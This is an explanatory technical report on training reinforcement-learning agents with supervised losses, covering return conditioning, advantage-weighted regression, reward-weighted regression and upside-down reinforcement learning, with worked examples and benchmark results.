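# Reinforcement learning as supervised learning: return conditioning and advantage weighting

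## Returns, credit assignment and supervised losses

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make sequences of decisions. The agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and training should make the total reward large even when an action leads to reward only many steps later. Supervised learning, which is simpler, adjusts a model until its predictions match the known answers to a set of examples. Return conditioning and advantage weighting belong to a family of methods that try to use supervised learning to train agents that obtain high total reward. These methods train a model to predict the actions in a record of past decisions. They use rewards only to drop some examples, count some more than others, or give the model an extra input.

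Treating reinforcement learning as supervised learning is attractive for practical reasons. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, describe supervised deep learning as stable and easy to scale. Reinforcement learning with neural networks has had successes such as beating human champions at Go, but it is sensitive to its settings and hard to replicate. However, a loss that scores one prediction at a time has no obvious way to account for consequences that arrive a hundred steps later.

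### Decisions, returns and values

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a rule for the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the ordered record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

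The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode. The return-to-go at a given step is the sum from that step to the end. An episode with rewards of 2, 0 and 5, in that order, has a return of 7, and its returns-to-go are 7, 5 and 5.

A corridor example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the remaining terms. The corridor is a column of five cells, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either end. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. In each of the three middle cells (A, B and C from top to bottom), the agent can move up or down, and the move always succeeds. Suppose for now that the policy chooses each direction with probability 1/2.

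The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a stated policy. The Q-function gives the same expectation after a particular first action, with the policy taking over from there. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. For the coin-flipping policy the numbers are these:

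| Cell | Value | Q of moving up | Q of moving down | Advantage of moving down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | +1/4 |
| C | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/4 |

Moving down from A gives no immediate reward, but it doubles the chance of eventually receiving the reward of 1. The advantage of moving up is −1/4 everywhere, because advantages average to zero under the policy that defines them.

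All of these quantities depend on the policy. If the agent moved up once from B and then down at every later step, it would turn round at A and still reach the bottom. The Q-value of the move up and the value of B would both be 1, so the advantage would be zero.

Many methods also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The table uses γ = 1. With γ = 0, which Murphy calls "completely myopic", only the last step down from C has a positive Q-value, even under the best policy. With γ = 0.9, under the best policy, moving down from B is worth 0.9 and the detour through A is worth 0.729, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route.

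### Credit assignment

Suppose an episode starts at B, goes up once and then down three times, and ends with the reward of 1. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those four moves contributed to the reward. There are two standard ways to do this.

One is the observed return, which scores each action by the return-to-go that followed it. Here all four moves score 1, including the move up, which was a mistake. Averaging over many coin-flipping episodes corrects this, because a move up from B precedes the reward a quarter of the time and a move down three quarters of the time. This takes a lot of data, though. Murphy notes that such estimates, called Monte Carlo estimates, have very high variance because each return adds up many random rewards, and that learning has to wait for the episode to end.

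The other source is bootstrapping, which means training a value estimate on a target that contains the value estimate of the next state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, temporal-difference learning, the basic method of this kind, changes the estimate by

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where η is a small step size. If the estimate for A is already correct at 1/4, the move up from B produces a target of 0 + 1/4, whatever luck the agent had afterwards. The mistake looks like a mistake straight away.

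The drawback is that the target is itself an estimate. If all estimates start at zero, the first successful episode raises only the estimate for C; a later step from B to C then raises the estimate for B, and so on back up the corridor. Errors spread back in the same way. Murphy points out that the update looks like a gradient step but is not one on any objective, and that it can diverge when a neural network represents the estimates. Some methods compromise by summing the real rewards for a few steps and then adding an estimate of the rest. A learned estimate of a value function or Q-function, however obtained, is called a critic.

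### Recorded data and behaviour cloning

In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the agent gathers new data as it improves. In offline reinforcement learning, the analyst instead has a fixed log and cannot change the assignments that produced it (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). The behaviour policy, written β here, is the policy or mixture of policies that produced the log. It might be a human driver, an older controller, or a crowd of people writing text.

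According to Murphy, the offline setting is hard because the log contains no information about actions nobody took, and the learner cannot try them. The finished policy may also encounter states that are not in the log.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use a log. It trains a policy to predict the recorded actions and ignores rewards. Training maximizes the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of state and action. With enough data, this drives the policy towards β as measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(β(a | s) / π(a | s)) under β, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. A policy cloned from coin-flipping episodes in the corridor also flips coins, and from B it collects the reward half the time. Cloning makes most sense when an expert produced the data.

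Even then, small errors can carry the policy into states the expert never visited, because the states it reaches depend on its own earlier actions. A low error on the expert's states guarantees little about how the policy will do in these new ones.

This subject applies to language models mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a KL penalty for moving far from the starting model. Here the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward typically arrives once, at the end.

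### What a per-sample loss contains

Written out, the loss for behaviour cloning is

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where θ stands for the parameters of the model and the sum runs over every recorded step i. Each term scores one prediction: the model receives a recorded state, gives probabilities for the actions, and incurs a penalty that is large when the recorded action had a low probability. Both the state and the action are constants taken from the log.

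Training follows the gradient of this sum, the direction in parameter space in which the loss changes fastest. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each recorded step contributes separately. No gradient passes through later states. If a change in θ makes the model favour a different action at step 3, the recorded state at step 4 stays the same, so the loss does not reflect how the new action would have affected that state. For a policy that uses only the current state, cutting all the trajectories into single steps and shuffling them would not change the loss. Models that also read the earlier part of a trajectory need that history kept in order, but it is also fixed.

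Unlike a supervised loss, the reinforcement learning objective is an average return over trajectories that the policy itself generates, so changing the action at step 3 changes the states and rewards that follow. A bootstrapped value loss falls between the two. It resembles ordinary regression, with one prediction and one target per recorded step, but the target changes as the estimates change and carries information from later states back to earlier ones.

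A purely supervised policy loss can therefore reflect distant consequences only through numbers computed before the gradient step. In the corridor, the loss term for a move down from B is the same whether the episode ended at the top or at the bottom, unless the term includes the outcome.

### Filter, weight or input

There are three ways to attach it, and one formula covers them:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ wᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ, cᵢ)

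Behaviour cloning has every weight wᵢ equal to 1 and no extra input cᵢ.

**As a filter**, the return determines which examples stay, so each weight is 1 or 0. A common baseline sorts the trajectories by return, keeps the top few per cent, and clones the behaviour in them. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains that this removes low-quality data, but that the best performance in the dataset limits what the procedure can reach. Filtering also discards any information about the environment that the poor trajectories contain. Success conditioning, which imitates only the actions from episodes labelled successful, is also a filter.

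The return or an advantage can be used as a weight that determines how much each example counts. Weights can take any non-negative value, so a mediocre action still contributes a little. Murphy describes a common method in which the weight grows exponentially with the estimated Q-value of the recorded action, and a temperature controls how steeply it grows. Training is still supervised regression on recorded actions, and the general name for this approach is weighted regression.

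Return conditioning uses the return **as an input**, without changing any example's weight in the loss. The model receives cᵢ alongside the state and learns which actions went with high returns and which with low ones. Training uses all the data, including bad episodes, and the user chooses a target return only when running the policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that the most obvious difference from the filter is that a filtered dataset yields only one policy, while a return-conditioned model can yield different policies for different requested returns. They consider the main difference to be that return conditioning is meant to transfer what the model learns from low-return trajectories, while the filter discards those trajectories.

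In each case the attached number can be an observed return, a return-to-go or a critic's output. The policy's loss stays supervised even when the weight or input comes from a critic trained by bootstrapping, so "supervised" describes the last step of such a method but not necessarily all of it.

### The policy that return conditioning learns

Filtering or weighting the data amounts to cloning a different mixture of it, so the effect on the policy is fairly easy to see. The effect of using the return as an input is less obvious, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues work it out for unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any policy.

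Among the recorded steps with state s and return g, the actions occur in proportions P(a | s, g). The average loss on those steps equals a constant plus the KL divergence from P(a | s, g) to the model's probabilities, so the loss is lowest when the two are equal. The trained policy is then π(a | s, g) = P(a | s, g).

Bayes' rule turns this into something more informative. The probability that a recorded step at s has both action a and return g can be factored in two ways:

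β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) = P(g | s) · π(a | s, g)

Dividing by P(g | s) gives

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The probability of an action given the requested return is the behaviour policy's probability of taking that action, multiplied by how likely the return was after the action and divided by how likely it was from that state overall. Actions after which the return was more likely than average for that state gain probability, and the others lose it.

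Under the formula, an action that the behaviour policy never took keeps probability zero. If a return never occurred from s, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer, so a real network's output for that return is extrapolation. P(g | s, a) also assumes that the behaviour policy carries on after the action, because the recorded episodes continued without regard to the requested return. The formula compares how probable one particular return is after each action, which is not the same as comparing the actions' average returns when outcomes depend on chance.

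The coin-flipping corridor provides a check. In cell B, the behaviour policy moves down half the time. The reward follows a move down from B with probability 3/4, and it follows from B overall with probability 1/2. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore moves down from B with probability (1/2)(3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4. The same calculation gives a probability of 1 in A, because moving up from A ends the episode with no reward, and 2/3 in C. An agent with these probabilities sometimes moves up, but it never leaves by the top and always collects the reward, even though the data came from a policy that chose its moves at random. The corridor can't settle whether such a predictor should be called an optimizer, because every move in it has a certain result.

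### A two-action example

A smaller problem, with random rewards again, has one state and one decision, after which the episode ends. A safe action always gives a return of 1. A gamble gives 3 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean return is 0.75. The behaviour policy took both actions equally often, so the mean return in the data is 0.875.

| Action | Share of the data | Possible returns | Mean return (Q) | Advantage |
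|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Gamble | 1/2 | 3 with probability 1/4, else 0 | 0.75 | −0.125 |

Playing safe every time gives the highest expected return, which is 1. Behaviour cloning keeps the even split and has an expected return of 0.875. In the log, three eighths of the episodes return 0, half return 1 and one eighth return 3, and every 3 came from the gamble.

With a single step, there is no need to assign credit across time, so any error a method makes here comes from how it handles chance. The report applies each of the following methods to this same choice and data.

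## Advantage-weighted regression: the return as a weight

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is behaviour cloning in which the weight of each recorded action grows exponentially with its estimated advantage. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* to do reinforcement learning with only two regressions, one for a value function and one for a policy. In the two-action example, AWR can favour the gamble because it exponentiates returns that include luck.

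### Earlier versions

The idea of fitting a policy to reward-weighted samples draws on statistics. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) related the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule Hinton described in 1989, to expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. They also showed that, under some conditions, an update is guaranteed to raise the mean return even though it changes the parameters a lot.

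Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, turned this into a regression for robot arms. A robot had to find motor commands that gave its hand a required acceleration, and the reward was higher the less those commands departed from a default. The reward came immediately, so there was no credit to assign across time. EM needs rewards that behave like probabilities, which cannot be negative, so Peters and Schaal passed each reward r through a positive transformation u(r). Their algorithm then alternates two steps:

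1. Give each sample from the current policy the weight qᵢ = u(rᵢ) / Σⱼ u(rⱼ).
2. Choose the parameters θ that maximize Σᵢ qᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

The second step is weighted cloning, and the whole procedure is called reward-weighted regression (RWR). Peters and Schaal used an exponential for u and let the algorithm adjust its steepness, which made learning about four times faster in a small one-dimensional test. In simulation, a three-joint arm learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of real-time training, and its commands were almost identical to the analytical optimum. A seven-joint arm took about six hours and tracked its target nearly as well, though its commands were further from the optimum.

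They required u to be strictly monotonic so that the transformation would leave the optimal solution unchanged. This was reasonable in their problem, where the state and action determined the reward. But when the reward is random, a monotonic transformation can change which action has the highest mean reward.

Later researchers extended RWR from immediate rewards to whole episodes, according to *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021). The name "advantage-weighted regression" is older than AWR. Neumann and Peters used it in 2008 for a method that trains a Q-function by bootstrapping.

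AWR's nearest predecessor is MARWIL (monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning), which Wang, Xiong and colleagues designed for fixed logs from unknown players in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (2018). MARWIL estimates an action's advantage as the return-to-go on the one recorded path minus a learned value, rescales it, and weights the action by the exponential of the result. Apart from the rescaling, this is AWR's policy step. Wang and colleagues proved that, with exact advantages, the policy MARWIL imitates is at least as good as the behaviour policy from every state.

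The MARWIL paper tests the method on a driving simulator, using data from ten runs by a good rule-based driver and ten runs of random actions. Plain cloning scored 2,710. At the strongest weighting tried, MARWIL scored 9,492 and a policy-gradient baseline scored 7,152. At the weakest, the baseline was ahead, 6,396 to 5,583. The paper also reports that an agent trained on millions of human replays of the mobile game King of Glory reached the level of an experienced human player in one-on-one games, but that test was proprietary.

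### Deriving the weight

Peng and colleagues write μ for the behaviour policy and β for a temperature. Their derivation starts from the expected improvement J(π) − J(μ), the expected return of a new policy π minus that of μ.

This difference can be rewritten in terms of advantages. Along any trajectory, add up the discounted terms rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where V is the value under μ. Each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum equals the return minus the value of the starting state. Averaging over trajectories generated by π gives

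J(π) − J(μ) = Σₛ d_π(s) Σₐ π(a | s) A(s, a)

where d_π(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under π, and A is the advantage under μ. The corridor from the previous section confirms this. Starting from B, a policy that always moves down takes two steps, each with an advantage of 1/4 under the coin-flipping policy. They add up to 1/2, which is exactly the rise in expected return from 1/2 to 1.

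However, the log contains the states that μ visited, so d_π is unknown. Peng and colleagues replace it with d_μ, an approximation that holds when the two policies are close but can be poor otherwise. For example, the coin-flipping policy takes four steps on average from B, so the approximate formula predicts an improvement of 4 × 1/4 = 1 for the always-down policy, twice the true figure.

For this reason they add a constraint that the average KL divergence from π to μ must not exceed a limit ε. A Lagrangian turns the constraint into a price β on each unit of divergence. For one state, the quantity to maximize becomes

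Σₐ π(a | s) A(s, a) − β Σₐ π(a | s) log(π(a | s) / μ(a | s))

with a further term to make the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a | s) to zero gives

log π(a | s) = log μ(a | s) + A(s, a)/β + constant

and therefore

π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum that normalizes the probabilities. A high temperature keeps the policy near μ, and a low one concentrates it on the recorded action with the highest advantage. As with return conditioning, an action that μ never takes keeps probability zero. In the two-action example, where the advantages are ±0.125, safe gets 56% of the probability at β = 1 and 92% at β = 0.1.

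The last step transfers π* to a neural network π_θ by minimizing the KL divergence from π* to π_θ. Apart from a constant, this divergence is the average of −log π_θ(a | s) under π*. Because π* is μ multiplied by a weight, an average under π* is a weighted average under μ, and the log already contains samples from μ. The loss is then

L(θ) = − Σᵢ exp(A(sᵢ, aᵢ)/β) log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

which is weighted cloning again. Nothing in it requires knowing the probabilities μ(a | s), so it works on logs from people or from lost software.

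The loss omits Z(s). As Wang and colleagues point out for MARWIL, this amounts to imitating the same policy under a slightly different distribution of states. A network that could represent any policy would learn the same policy with or without Z(s), but a limited network fits some states more closely than others.

The value V(s) inside the advantage has a similar role. Subtracting it multiplies every weight at s by the same factor, so the ideal policy for that state does not change. But without it, at β = 1, an average action in a state worth 10 would count about 22,000 times as much as an average action in a state worth 0. Training would then fit the network almost entirely to high-value states.

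### The algorithm

AWR normally runs as a loop that gathers its own data. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for about 2,000 steps and add the results to a replay buffer, a store of the 50,000 most recent steps.
2. Fit the value function V to the returns in the buffer by least squares.
3. Fit the policy to the actions in the buffer with the weighted loss above.

In each iteration of their experiments, Peng and colleagues took 200 gradient steps on the value function and 1,000 on the policy. The buffer holds data from many earlier versions of the policy, so μ is a mixture of them. Peng and colleagues extend the derivation to this case by fitting one value function to the whole buffer. This function estimates the average value across the mixture.

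The return in steps 2 and 3 can be the observed return-to-go. By default, though, Peng and colleagues use TD(λ), which blends observed rewards with the value estimate from the previous iteration. Write δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) for the surprise at step t, meaning how much better the step turned out than V predicted. If one value function serves throughout, the estimated advantage is

δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

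The advantage estimate is the observed return-to-go minus V(sₜ) when λ = 1, and only the first temporal-difference error when λ = 0. AWR uses λ = 0.95, so it bootstraps to some extent, but the value and policy fits are still ordinary regressions.

Exponential weights can become very large and destabilize training, so the algorithm caps them at 20. All experiments fix the temperature at 0.05 instead of treating it as a multiplier and recalculating it to meet a chosen ε. Taken literally, these two settings give the same weight to every estimated advantage above about 0.15.

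### What the 2019 experiments found

The main tests used OpenAI Gym, a standard set of simulated control tasks. Peng and colleagues compared AWR with RWR and five established methods. TRPO and PPO learn from data the current policy has just gathered, while DDPG, TD3 and SAC reuse old data and train a Q-function by bootstrapping. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of final returns over five training runs for most of these methods.

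| Task | PPO | TD3 | SAC | RWR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1161 ± 389 | 4285 ± 671 | 5909 ± 371 | 181 ± 19 | 5067 ± 256 |
| HalfCheetah | 4920 ± 429 | 4309 ± 1238 | 9297 ± 1206 | 1400 ± 370 | 9136 ± 184 |
| Hopper | 1391 ± 304 | 935 ± 489 | 2769 ± 552 | 605 ± 114 | 3405 ± 121 |
| Humanoid | 695 ± 59 | 81 ± 17 | 8048 ± 700 | 509 ± 18 | 4996 ± 697 |
| LunarLander | 121 ± 49 | – | – | 185 ± 23 | 229 ± 2 |
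| Walker2d | 2617 ± 362 | 4212 ± 427 | 5805 ± 587 | 406 ± 64 | 5813 ± 483 |

AWR was clearly ahead on Hopper and LunarLander and level with SAC on Walker2d. SAC was far ahead on Humanoid, and DDPG had the highest score on HalfCheetah, at 10,563. AWR also needed more data than the best methods that reuse old data. These were strong results in 2019 for an algorithm made of two regressions. The gap between AWR and RWR is surprisingly large given how similar their policy losses are.

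In a second set of tests, simulated characters had to copy motion-capture clips. On a scale where 1 is the maximum return, AWR scored 0.78 on a humanoid cartwheel and 0.77 on a spinning kick. A highly tuned version of PPO scored 0.76 and 0.70, and RWR scored 0.03 and 0.05. On three simulated dog movements, RWR did about as well as PPO, and AWR matched or beat both.

Peng and colleagues removed parts of AWR one at a time to see which mattered. Training only on the latest policy's data made learning unstable, possibly because the network overfitted to a small sample. Removing the value baseline also hurt performance noticeably, which fits the arithmetic above about states of unequal value. Replacing TD(λ) with observed returns did less harm, and the algorithm stayed competitive on some tasks. They also tried replay buffers of 5,000 to 500,000 steps. Larger buffers made training steadier but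 could slow it down, because μ changes slowly and the KL penalty keeps the new policy close to μ.

In the offline tests, AWR learned from fixed recordings of policies already trained with SAC, with a million steps from each policy. It matched or exceeded those policies and did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, which are more complicated methods built for fixed datasets. Plain cloning often beat standard TD3 and SAC in this setting. The recordings came from competent policies, so imitation was already a good strategy. The results are therefore weaker evidence about logs that mix good and bad behaviour. The MARWIL experiments on noisy driving data test that case more directly.

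*Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) identifies a limitation of AWR when every state in the buffer occurs only once, as is nearly always true when states are camera images or continuous measurements. Each state then has a single recorded action, and the loss there is lowest when the network gives that action probability 1, whatever its weight. With a flexible enough network, AWR therefore reduces to plain cloning, whether or not luck affected the returns.

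Their test was a game in which the agent flips one of N bits at each of five steps, gaining 1 for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing 1 for the reverse. AWR's performance began to fall at N = 8, and for N between 20 and 30 it struggled to flip even one bit correctly. Their own method, which uses a learned Q-function to weigh several possible actions in each state, still did well at N = 30. In practice a network also generalizes between similar states, so the relative weights of neighbouring examples influence which action it favours. AWR depends on this generalization, which the theorem does not cover.

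### Exponentiating luck

The derivation of AWR uses an expected return, which the algorithm replaces with the return of one recorded episode. This makes the weights too large on average, because E[exp(R/β)] is greater than exp(E[R]/β) whenever the return R varies. Luck would cancel out over many episodes if the returns were averaged directly, without the exponential.

In the two-action example, with β = 1, a safe action always has the weight exp(1) = 2.72. A gamble has the weight exp(3) = 20.1 when it wins and exp(0) = 1 when it loses. Its average weight is 5.77, higher than the exponential of its mean return, exp(0.75) = 2.12. Because both actions are equally common in the data, the regression gives the gamble 5.77 / (5.77 + 2.72) = 68% of the probability. Subtracting the baseline of 0.875 doesn't change either action's share, since there is only one state.

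| Return used in the weight | β | Probability of the gamble | Expected return of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 44% | 0.89 |
| Expected | 0.1 | 8% | 0.98 |
| Sampled | 1 | 68% | 0.83 |
| Sampled | 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0.75 |

Plain cloning has an expected return of 0.875, so weighting by sampled returns makes the policy worse than ignoring the rewards. Lowering the temperature strengthens the preference for the gamble, when it should strengthen the preference for the better action. Raising it helps very little. The safe action becomes more likely than the gamble above β ≈ 3.8, but its probability never exceeds 50.4%. More data doesn't help, because these are the probabilities that the regression approaches with unlimited data.

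The exponential causes this result. Weighting by the sampled return itself would give average weights of 1 and 0.75, and the safe action would get a probability of 57%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a form of RWR with such linear weights, which converges to an optimal policy when repeated under certain conditions.

In decision theory, the average of exp(R/β) is called exponential utility. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes maximizing it as risk-seeking when the multiplier on the return is positive, as 1/β is here, and as equivalent to maximizing the plain expectation when the multiplier approaches zero. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026), agents moved through a grid world with a cliff and random movement. Those trained with a positive multiplier tended to walk close to the edge, while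 those with a negative one kept away. Neither work is about AWR, but AWR with sampled returns weights each action by the same kind of average.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in an appendix. Their derivation for the replay buffer requires the expected return averaged over all the past policies, but they use the return from a single recorded episode instead. They note that this biases the exponentiated advantage, because the average should be taken before exponentiating, and report that the estimate works well in practice. They attribute the bias to the mixture of policies, but randomness in the environment causes the same problem even with a single policy.

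Their benchmarks would not have exposed it, because most of the tasks are deterministic physics simulations, where returns vary mainly with the starting state and the policy's own later choices. The agent can learn to repeat a lucky sequence of choices. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) makes this point about exponential utility in general. Seeking risk may help in a deterministic environment, where an agent can reproduce a past trajectory exactly, but it does not reliably improve the expected return.

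TD(λ) reduces the bias when the outcome of the gamble is decided well after the action. Suppose the gamble leads to a waiting state, with a correctly learned value of 0.75, and pays out some steps later. The surprise at the moment of choice is then 0.75 − 0.875 = −0.125, which is the true advantage. The payout later adds a surprise of +2.25 or −0.75, which TD(λ) shrinks by a factor of λ for each step of delay. With λ = 0.95, β = 1 and no discounting, the gamble's share is 53% after a delay of ten steps and 44% after fifty, the latter being almost exactly the correct figure. In the original example, the payout is immediate and the episode ends, so TD(λ) makes no difference. Even λ = 0 cannot average out the luck in the next reward or state.

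The cap on the weights also has a large effect, although Peng and colleagues introduced it to keep gradients from exploding. At their settings, a temperature β of 0.05 and a cap of 20, a win gets a weight of 20 and a loss almost none, so the gamble's average weight is 5. The safe action's weight is exp(0.125/0.05) = 12.2, so the gamble's share falls to 29%. With the same cap, the gamble's share is 59% at β = 0.1, and at β = 1 the weights never reach the cap.

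This protection depends partly on the numbers chosen. As the temperature falls further, the capped weights approach a filter that keeps every action whose return exceeded V(s) and drops the rest. The policy then favours whichever action exceeds V(s) most often, even if that action usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot.

A more direct remedy is to average over luck before taking the exponential. Kozakowski and colleagues do this by training a critic to estimate Q(s, a) and computing the weight from that estimate. With accurate Q-values, the policy in the two-action example again chooses the safe action 56% of the time at β = 1 and 92% at β = 0.1. The drawback is that the policy now depends on how well the critic has learned those averages.

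## Upside-down reinforcement learning: the return as a command

Upside-down reinforcement learning trains a network to predict an action from the current state and a command, such as "obtain a return of 50 in the next 20 steps". It uses no critic and gives every training example the same weight. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed the idea, and *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a working algorithm. The method is called "upside-down" because the network takes a return as input and predicts an action, the reverse of a Q-function.

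The agent collects its own data, so each version of the policy produces the examples that train the next one. This loop can find an optimal policy in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one it can settle on a poor policy or even make an optimal one worse.

### Commands and relabelling

A command consists of a desired return dʳ and a desired horizon dʰ, the number of steps in which to obtain it. For a fixed set of trajectories, Srivastava and colleagues define the ideal network, which they call the behaviour function, by counting:

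B(a | s, dʳ, dʰ) = Nₐ(s, dʳ, dʰ) / N(s, dʳ, dʰ)

N is the number of recorded segments that start in state s, last dʰ steps and collect a total reward of dʳ, and Nₐ is the number of those that begin with action a. This is return conditioning with the horizon as an additional input.

The right action can depend on the horizon. In a small example from the same paper, one action gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only move gives a reward of −1, while another action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. To get a return of 1, the agent must take the second action if the horizon is one step and the first if it is two. In the corridor from the opening section, a policy conditioned only on a return of 1 sometimes moves up from the middle cell. If the command also specifies two steps, the policy always moves down, because no other route is short enough.

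Counting doesn't work when no recorded segment matches the command, so a network approximates the proportions and generalizes between similar cases. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) uses a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, for the same purpose.

A reward measures how well the agent's action turned out, but doesn't show which action would have been correct. Relabelling avoids this problem. The algorithm picks two time steps in a past episode, adds up the rewards between them, and treats that total and the elapsed time as the command. The recorded action then counts as a correct response, whatever the agent was trying to do. Schmidhuber points out that a single 1,000-step trial yields about half a million such examples.

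Schmidhuber also suggests the command "obtain more than this reward", with training examples taken from every segment that exceeded that reward. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents on commands that specify a relation between a given number and the return. This worked in a simple choice problem and in CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

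### The training loop

Srivastava and colleagues start with a few episodes of random actions in a replay buffer and then repeat three steps:

1. Train the network on relabelled segments from the buffer.
2. Select the episodes with the highest returns, and compute the mean M and standard deviation S of those returns. Draw new desired returns uniformly between M and M + S, and use the average length of the selected episodes as the desired horizon.
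3. Run new episodes under these commands and add them to the buffer.

In the lunar-landing task, the buffer held 600 episodes, the best 100 determined the commands, and each round added 20 new episodes. The command changes during an episode to reflect the remaining return and time. If the agent starts with the command "a return of 50 in 20 steps" and receives a reward of 10 on the first step, the next command is "a return of 40 in 19 steps".

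The loss does not favour high returns. The buffer and the commands push the agent to improve: the buffer keeps only the best episodes so far, and the commands specify returns slightly higher than those episodes typically achieved. Improvement therefore depends on the network generalizing to higher returns, or on random variation in its actions producing a better episode. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a poor choice of commands can slow learning or stop it.

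Their experiments used only segments that run to the end of an episode. This discards many possible examples, but it suits tasks where the aim is the total return.

### The 2019 experiments

Srivastava and colleagues tested upside-down reinforcement learning on four tasks, with 20 training runs per algorithm after tuning. Their baselines included DQN, which trains a Q-function by bootstrapping, and A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic.

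| Task | Baselines | Upside-down reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft | DQN, A2C | Above 200, the threshold for solving the task; similar to DQN, behind A2C |
| TakeCover: dodge fireballs, seen as images | DQN, A2C | Comfortably ahead of both |
| Swimmer: propel a jointed body through liquid | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| InvertedDoublePendulum: balance two linked poles | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | Much slower; most runs reached the maximum of about 9,300, but some failed |

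These were good results for a new method, although other algorithms had already solved all four tasks, and the baselines were not the strongest available in 2019.

The method did best against the baselines when the experimenters withheld all rewards until the last step of an episode. The baselines became unstable, learned very slowly or failed. On LunarLander, the only baseline that performed well was A2C with returns summed over 20 steps, and only with very few of its settings. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance, and on the pendulum it improved, approaching what PPO achieved with ordinary rewards. Relabelling attaches the final reward directly to every action in the episode, without a chain of estimates.

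The trained agents could also produce lower returns on command. For one LunarLander agent, the correlation between desired and obtained returns was about 0.98. Other agents followed commands less reliably. One trained on delayed rewards scored above 200 for most commands, including many that asked for less. In TakeCover, where monsters appear and shoot at random, asking for a higher return mainly increased the spread of the returns rather than their mean.

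Networks can easily learn to ignore the command, especially early in training, when the data are not very diverse. Adding the command to the state as extra inputs gave inconsistent results. Srivastava and colleagues got more reliable training from networks in which the command multiplies the signals computed from the state.

### Reward-conditioned policies

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a very similar method at about the same time and also found that multiplication worked better. Their policy takes a state and a target Z, which is the discounted return-to-go in one variant, RCP-R, and an estimated advantage in the other, RCP-A. The estimated advantage is the observed return-to-go minus the output of a separately trained value function.

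Their derivation starts from the same constrained problem as AWR. For whole trajectories τ with return Z, the solution is

p*(τ, Z) ∝ p_μ(τ, Z) exp(Z/β)

where μ is the behaviour policy and β the temperature. AWR puts the exponential into the loss as a weight. Kumar and colleagues split the formula into two parts instead:

p*(τ | Z) ∝ p_μ(τ | Z)

p*(Z) ∝ p_μ(Z) exp(Z/β)

The policy learns the first part by unweighted prediction. The exponential affects only the second part, which determines how often to request each return. This keeps exponential weights out of the loss, where they can leave most examples with almost no influence.

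This doesn't remove the bias towards luck. In the two-action example, drawing targets from p*(Z) at β = 1 and following the conditioned policy gives the gamble a probability of 68%, the same as AWR with sampled returns. RCP-A has the same problem there, because its advantages also contain the sampled return. It labels a winning gamble +2.125 and the safe action only +0.125.

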